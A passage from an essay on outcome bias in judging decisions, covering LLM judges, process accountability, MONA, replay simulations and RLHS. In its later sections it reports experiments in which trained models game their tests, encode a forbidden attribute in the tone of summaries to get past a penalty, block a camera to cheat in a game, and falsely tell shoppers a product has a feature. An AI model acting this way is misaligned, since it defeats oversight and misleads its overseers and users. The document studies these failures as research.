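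Nakayashiki also cites Horowitz and Plonsky, who reported in 2025 that models react strongly to the most recent results when they make the same kind of choice repeatedly. Such an agent may drop a good option after one failure. Giving recent results extra weight is sensible when conditions change, so the reaction is a mistake only if it is stronger than the rate of change justifies. Nakayashiki's readers hardly reacted to the latest failure unless they also had a lesson about it, perhaps because they could read each tool's record in the log and didn't have to learn it from experience.

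*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 language models for eight biases, collecting 2.8 million responses. It did not test for outcome bias or hindsight bias.

Models may also attribute failure to luck more readily than they do success. In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) asked three models to explain why people in short stories had succeeded or failed. The models tended to credit success to effort or ability and to blame failure on luck or a difficult task. A grader with this habit would overrate lucky advisers without being too hard on unlucky ones. But the study was about bias between demographic groups, and the models were asked to explain outcomes, not to rate decisions.

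### Right answer, broken reasoning

A grader who accepts bad reasoning because the final answer is right is also judging by results. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested this in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* with 500 questions, mostly from maths and science, using material from an earlier benchmark, CALM. Each question has two answers that reach the correct result, one clearer than the other. GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten the clearer answer so that its reasoning was nonsense but its result stayed correct, so a good judge should prefer the other one.

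After adjusting for verdicts that change by chance, GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked the broken reasoning in 35 of every 100 cases. GPT-4o, from 2024, overlooked it in 1 of every 100. The rates for five judges from 2026 ranged from 2 per 100 (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 10 per 100 (Gemini 3.8 Flash). Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text, and their rates ranged from 1 to 12 per 100.

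These rates are low, but the flaws were obvious. One answer about the price of a pen divides by "the number of unicorn horns in a fairy's tale" and subtracts the square root of a dragon's scale. A judge that misses flaws this obvious one time in ten would probably miss a careless adviser's errors much more often.

The test also differs from outcome bias in two ways. Both answers are correct, so the judge never has to choose between sound reasoning with a bad result and poor reasoning with a good one. Luck also plays a much smaller part in maths than in strategy. A wrong answer in maths shows that there was a mistake in the reasoning, whereas a negotiating plan can fail without containing any mistake.

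Some other influences on these judges were much stronger. Rewriting one of the answers in an emotional tone changed 29 to 38 of every 100 verdicts by the 2026 judges, beyond the changes expected by chance, though it may also have made the answers less clear. A developer who uses a model's verdicts as rewards would therefore have to consider bias from tone as well as from results.

### The bypass operation, again

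The most direct test would be to give a model one of Baron and Hershey's cases, vary only the ending, and ask it to rate the decision. A short arXiv search in October 2026 found no study that does this with current models as judges in their own right.

The closest evidence comes from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which includes the bypass case. The researchers surveyed 2,058 Americans, who showed outcome bias when they first rated the physician's decision and again when they repeated the task weeks later. They also built a "digital twin" of each person, a language model instructed to respond as that person would. They gave the twin the person's other answers but withheld these ratings, so that they could test how well the twin predicted them. But a twin's rating is a prediction of what someone else would say, and a model could predict outcome bias in people yet avoid it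 when grading for itself.

A further problem with published cases is that models may have read about them. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the twins showed a strong preference for default options in a classic experiment but not in a new one. The researchers think the twins had picked up the classic result from their training text. A model may likewise be repeating what it has read about the experiment when it marks down the physician after the patient dies, or following advice it has read when it ignores the death.

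Historical decisions are no better. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that models learn from accounts written after an event as well as from those written at the time. A model asked to rate Kennedy's blockade can therefore still draw on how the crisis ended, even if the prompt doesn't mention it.

A new test would have to separate three possible causes of a lower rating after a failure. The model might have memorized the published experiment, it might have picked up from human writing a general habit of judging by results, or it might be treating the failure as reasonable evidence that the decision maker missed something. Newly written cases would largely rule out memorization, and bets on a fair roulette wheel with known odds would rule out missed information. If a model still rated the same bet lower after a loss, the most likely explanation would be a habit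 learned from human writing, though later training could also be the cause.

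## Can graders judge the decision instead, and what is lost?

Graders can judge the decision itself, which keeps luck out of the grade, but they lose any evidence the result could have given about things they can't see. The loss is small when the record shows what the adviser knew and the grader can evaluate it. It is large when advisers can hide what they knew or write convincingly about poor choices. The main methods are to hide the result from graders, grade advisers on their process, reward a model's individual steps, or replay the decision many times in a simulation.

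### Hiding the result

To hide the result from the grader, someone else collects what the adviser knew and wrote at the time and removes anything that reveals the outcome. Giving graders all the facts is not enough to prevent outcome bias, since luck still swayed the fully informed principals in *Good decision vs. good results*.

Few researchers seem to have directly tested hiding the result from graders. For a master's thesis, Hamers asked business students to evaluate a company's risky decisions. Some students read that the decisions had turned out well, some that they had turned out badly, and some nothing about the result. Those who read nothing about the result gave ratings as high as those who read about a success, and only those who read about a failure gave lower ones. The studies of the bypass operation left open whether the bias comes from knowing about a success or a failure, and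 this result suggests that in this case it came from failure. But this is one student thesis about one company, and knowing about a success might well raise the ratings of a decision that looked foolish beforehand.

Showing graders a good and a bad result side by side can increase outcome bias. In *Overcoming the outcome bias* (2016), Sezer, Zhang and colleagues ran five experiments in which people evaluated someone whose fair intentions led to a bad result, someone whose selfish intentions led to a good one, or both together. The researchers expected the contrast to reduce the bias by making people notice that good decisions sometimes end badly. Instead, people who saw both paid less attention to intentions when rewarding and punishing, and showed more outcome bias when recommending how to divide money between investment managers.

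Emphasising intentions before revealing the results helped people who saw both cases overcome the bias. The experiments concern fair and selfish intentions, so the findings may not fully apply to judging how well someone weighed the odds. Francesca Gino, whose data in other papers have been questioned, is a co-author. According to Many Co-Authors, a website that collects accounts from researchers who published with her, she took no part in collecting data for any of these five experiments.

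A firm could use the same order, with graders rating the decision before they learn the result. They could then change the rating only if they could say what they had learned from the result about the adviser's information. Hiding the result fails if graders can guess it. If a ministry reviewed only its failures, graders would know that every decision had turned out badly, so it would have to include some successes. Hiding the result can't work for a decision as famous as Kennedy's blockade, because graders already know how it turned out.

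The larger problem is that hiding the result also hides evidence of what only the adviser knew. In the earlier example, half the advisers are careful and succeed 80% of the time, and the other half are careless and succeed 50% of the time. A grader reads the notes from one case and must say which kind of adviser wrote them. The table shows how often the grader is right, assuming graders who see the result use it without bias.

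| How often the notes point to the right answer | Grader sees only the notes | Grader also sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% |
| 70% | 70% | 70.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first row applies when careless advisers can fake their notes perfectly. If the notes point to the right answer with probability a, the odds that an adviser with good notes and a failed case is careful are:

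a / (1 − a) × 0.2 / 0.5

These odds drop below 1 to 1 when a is less than about 71%. If the notes are better than that, one failure is too little evidence to overturn them, so hiding it doesn't make the firm's yes-or-no judgment any worse. A long run of failures could overturn them.

### Directors in court

Courts judge company directors' decisions in roughly this way. Under the *business judgment rule*, best known from the US state of Delaware, a court presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Shareholders who sue over a decision that lost money have to rebut that presumption, for example by showing that a director had a personal interest in the deal. If they can't, the court won't consider whether the decision was wise.

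The judge usually knows how the decision turned out, since the loss is often the reason for the lawsuit. The rule limits the questions the judge may ask but doesn't hide the result. It sets this limit because judges are not business experts, and because directors who had to pay for every honest risk that failed would avoid many risks worth taking.

Directors who prepare poorly can lose this protection even if the result looks good. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against directors who had approved the sale of their company, Trans Union, at a two-hour meeting with little information about its value. The sale price was well above the shares' market price.

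The rule's weakness is that a court examines how directors decided much more closely than what they decided. Directors can hire consultants, hold long meetings and keep careful minutes, and still make a bad decision that no court will review. That may be acceptable when a court is deciding whether directors should be liable. The same test is a worse basis for deciding whom to hire, because a firm wants to know which directors choose well.

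### Grading advisers on their process

Intelligence agencies have a strong reason to want to be judged on something other than results. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) write in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that governments ask agencies to predict events that may be inherently unpredictable, then blame them for both missed threats and false alarms. Under *process accountability*, analysts answer for how they reached an estimate, whatever happened afterwards, while *outcome accountability* holds them responsible only for its accuracy.

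Researchers compared grading by accuracy with grading by process in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. Between August 2014 and June 2015, 1,850 people forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. All had the same 90 minutes of training. The researchers then told some, chosen at random, that only accuracy would count, others that only the quality of their process would count, and a third group that both would count equally.

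Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. For the other half, trained forecasters outside the experiment rated how useful each written explanation was and how well it applied the training. The table shows the accuracy of each group's average forecast and how often an explanation led one of these raters to change their own forecast.

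| What counted | Brier score (lower is better) | Readings that changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both equally | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

This version of the Brier score adds the squared errors for every possible answer, so someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. The gap between the accuracy and process groups was small (d = 0.23). For individual forecasters it was even smaller, and statistically significant on only one of two measures of accuracy. Individuals in the two groups did about equally well on early questions, but those graded on accuracy did better on later ones.

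In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the techniques from the training were more accurate, yet the group with the most reason to use them did worst. Perhaps rewarding people for using a technique makes them use it more often but with less thought. A different process score might have worked better, and the researchers had only one chance to design theirs.

The tournament is good evidence for grading by results when there are many results. With more than 130 questions, much of the luck averages out, and forecasters couldn't influence the events they were predicting. Tomasik (2013) argues similarly in *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?* that judging by results is sometimes the best way to improve performance, but not when people already know a lot about which option is best or when repeated trial and error isn't practical. A mediator with four cases a year,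 or a government deciding whether to risk a war, is much closer to that situation than these forecasters were.

Process rules can also make people conform. In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) had people make predictions from several partly reliable clues. People who had to answer for their process stuck too closely to the rules they were given, while those who had to answer for results strayed too far from them.

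Suppose a ministry's guidelines recommend an early concession, which works 70% of the time. If the other side changes its strategy and the success rate falls to 40%, negotiators graded on process may keep making early concessions because following the guidelines protects them. Negotiators graded on results may abandon the rule after one unlucky failure, even though it still works 70% of the time. Patil and colleagues found that the advantage of process accountability depends on the quality of the rules, the amount of unavoidable uncertainty, and the group's norms.

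### Rewarding each step

Developers can grade a model's process by rewarding its individual steps or plans. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to Uesato and colleagues, whose 2022 paper on maths word problems proposed giving feedback on each step, and to Lightman and colleagues, who studied it further in 2023.

Step rewards can make learning easier even where luck plays no part. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to find routes through a network. One training method, Q-learning, estimates the value of each possible next move. These estimates were biased when the model earned a reward only for a completely valid route. Rewarding it for reaching the target and penalising every move along a link that didn't exist removed the bias. Another method, from the same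 family as GRPO, learned correct routes from results alone, though its answers became less varied. A program can check every link in this puzzle, but no program can check a step in a negotiation that way.

Step rewards don't guarantee good steps, because ordinary reinforcement learning adds them up. A model can learn to take a step that looks harmless now because it makes a large reward easier to collect later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", prevents this by changing what each step is trained to maximise:

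Ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

MONA: reward for this step + an overseer's forecast of how much the step will help later

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed MONA to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers would not want. MONA also keeps luck out of the reward, provided the overseer makes the forecast without seeing what the step led to. With the sound move that wins 60% of the time and the unsound one that wins 40%, rewarding results favoured the unsound move in 16% of pairs. An overseer who forecasts 0.6 and 0.4 always favours the sound move. But if the overseer swaps the two forecasts, the reward favours the unsound move in every pair, and further training strengthens the mistake.

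In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program, earning rewards for valid tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so code that didn't solve the problem could still pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on independent tests.

In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers made up the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. They penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. It scored higher than it could have with honest summaries.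 The model trained with MONA didn't use nationality and scored about as well as is possible without it.

MONA can't reward a brilliant step that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, that top players first took for a blunder. MONA also can't stop a model from earning approval with one persuasive but bad step. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for existing systems, where they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking.

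The forecasts in some of their experiments came from rules or calculations that a real overseer wouldn't have. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced them with forecasts from a trained classifier. In this small computer game, an agent should push one box into a hole, but it can earn more by blocking a camera and pushing in two. The results were:

| Training | Cheated | Did what the designers wanted |
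|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact forecasts | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned forecasts (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

With learned forecasts, the agent mostly failed to do anything useful. But Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the failure may reflect too little training more than poor forecasts. An agent that has barely learned to push boxes also gives little evidence about whether a competent one would cheat.

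### Replaying the decision

A developer who doesn't trust an overseer's forecast can replace it with a simulation. The simulation starts many times from the moment of the decision, with different luck each time, and the grade is the average result:

Grade = real success rate + simulator's error + remaining luck

More replays shrink only the last term, so they can make a wrong answer look certain. Suppose a patient offer really succeeds 60% of the time and a threat 40%. The simulator is right about the offer, but its governments give in too easily, so threats succeed 70% of the time. After one replay of each option, the threat is ahead 28% of the time and behind 18%. After 100 replays of each, it is ahead about 92% of the time, and after 1,000 almost always.

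An error that raised both success rates equally would not change the ranking. The ranking would change only if the simulator overestimated the threat's success rate relative to the offer's by more than 20 percentage points, which is the real difference between them. Replays are therefore more reliable for telling a very good option from a very bad one than for choosing between two close ones.

Real results from many advisers can be combined to help check the simulator, even if there are too few to grade any one adviser. If threats really work 40% of the time, there is an 87% chance that 20 independent cases will include ten or fewer successes. If threats work 70% of the time, as in the simulator, the chance is only 5%. The check is less reliable if advisers make threats only when they expect them to work.

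A model can also learn to exploit a simulation. In a variation of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with a replay, in which a second model with fixed parameters read the summary and made the decision. The first model again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the second model responded to it. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its consequences. They grant that a simulation has one advantage over the real world, since a model can't learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out.

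### When convincing text earns the grade

A grader who sees only the reasoning may reward how well it is written. This is the strongest argument for also considering outcomes, and *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence for it. The researchers trained chatbots to advise shoppers. For example, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see which of three televisions has it.

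In ordinary *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Liang and colleagues had a larger language model play the customer and rate the chatbot. When it gave ratings right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while customers' purchases got worse. One chatbot falsely claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution. In the alternative, RLHS, the simulated customer made a choice and learned whether the product met the requirement before rating the chatbot.

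The researchers then had 200 people try chatbots trained in each way. A purchase scored 1 if it was the cheapest suitable product, less if a cheaper suitable one was available, and −1 if it was unsuitable. Buying nothing scored 0.

| | Trained on ratings before the consequences | Trained on ratings after them |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning about the product | 2.65 | 3.71 |
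| Average score of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. The chatbot that misled them would have scored slightly higher if they had rated only the conversation.

These ratings don't show outcome bias, because the result revealed information the chatbot already had. Honest strategic advice, however, can fail by chance. Rating it after one simulated ending would make the reward depend partly on luck again, so a developer would need to show the rater many endings or their average.

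Liang and colleagues argue that their method works even if the simulator is inaccurate. The chatbot's words to the customer don't affect the simulator's estimate of the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. That seems right about lying, but the method doesn't protect against the simulator's other mistakes. If the simulator wrongly treats one brand as reliable, the chatbot can learn to recommend that brand without trying to deceive anyone.

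Farquhar and colleagues disagree with the approach for a different reason. They accept that rating answers after seeing the consequences may reduce flattery, but worry that it encourages plans that take several steps to produce good-looking consequences, as in the loan experiment. For future systems more capable than people, they would rather keep the overseer's forecast and find other ways to catch individual misleading answers. The better choice probably depends on which failure is more likely. A shopping chatbot can easily mislead a customer in one answer and has little opportunity to carry out a long plan, so showing raters the consequences makes sense there.

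Graders that are language models may be especially likely to overrate fluent answers. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (Atkinson, 2026) compared systems that advise a university on which students need help, using records of 800 students. By a reference rule, about 30% of them needed some action eight weeks into the course. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, recommended action for 73%. Atkinson reports that a model judge nevertheless gave higher scores to fluent recommendations to intervene, and that its ranking of the systems bore little relation to how often they agreed with the rule. A confident explanation of why a student needed a call from a tutor scored higher than a correct but terse "no action".

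Better instructions may not reliably fix the problem. In Nakayashiki's experiment, telling the models that wrote lessons to judge the decision helped only some of them. When Atkinson told the adviser not to intervene too often, it intervened too rarely.

The study has weaknesses. Atkinson, who works for a company, designed the system that the chatbots were compared with. The reference rule also uses each student's final result. A student who was struggling in week eight but recovered and passed could count as never having needed help, though offering it may have been sensible at the time. The rule for identifying bad advice therefore has some outcome bias itself. A fairer measure would compare students who looked alike in week eight but differed in whether they got a call.
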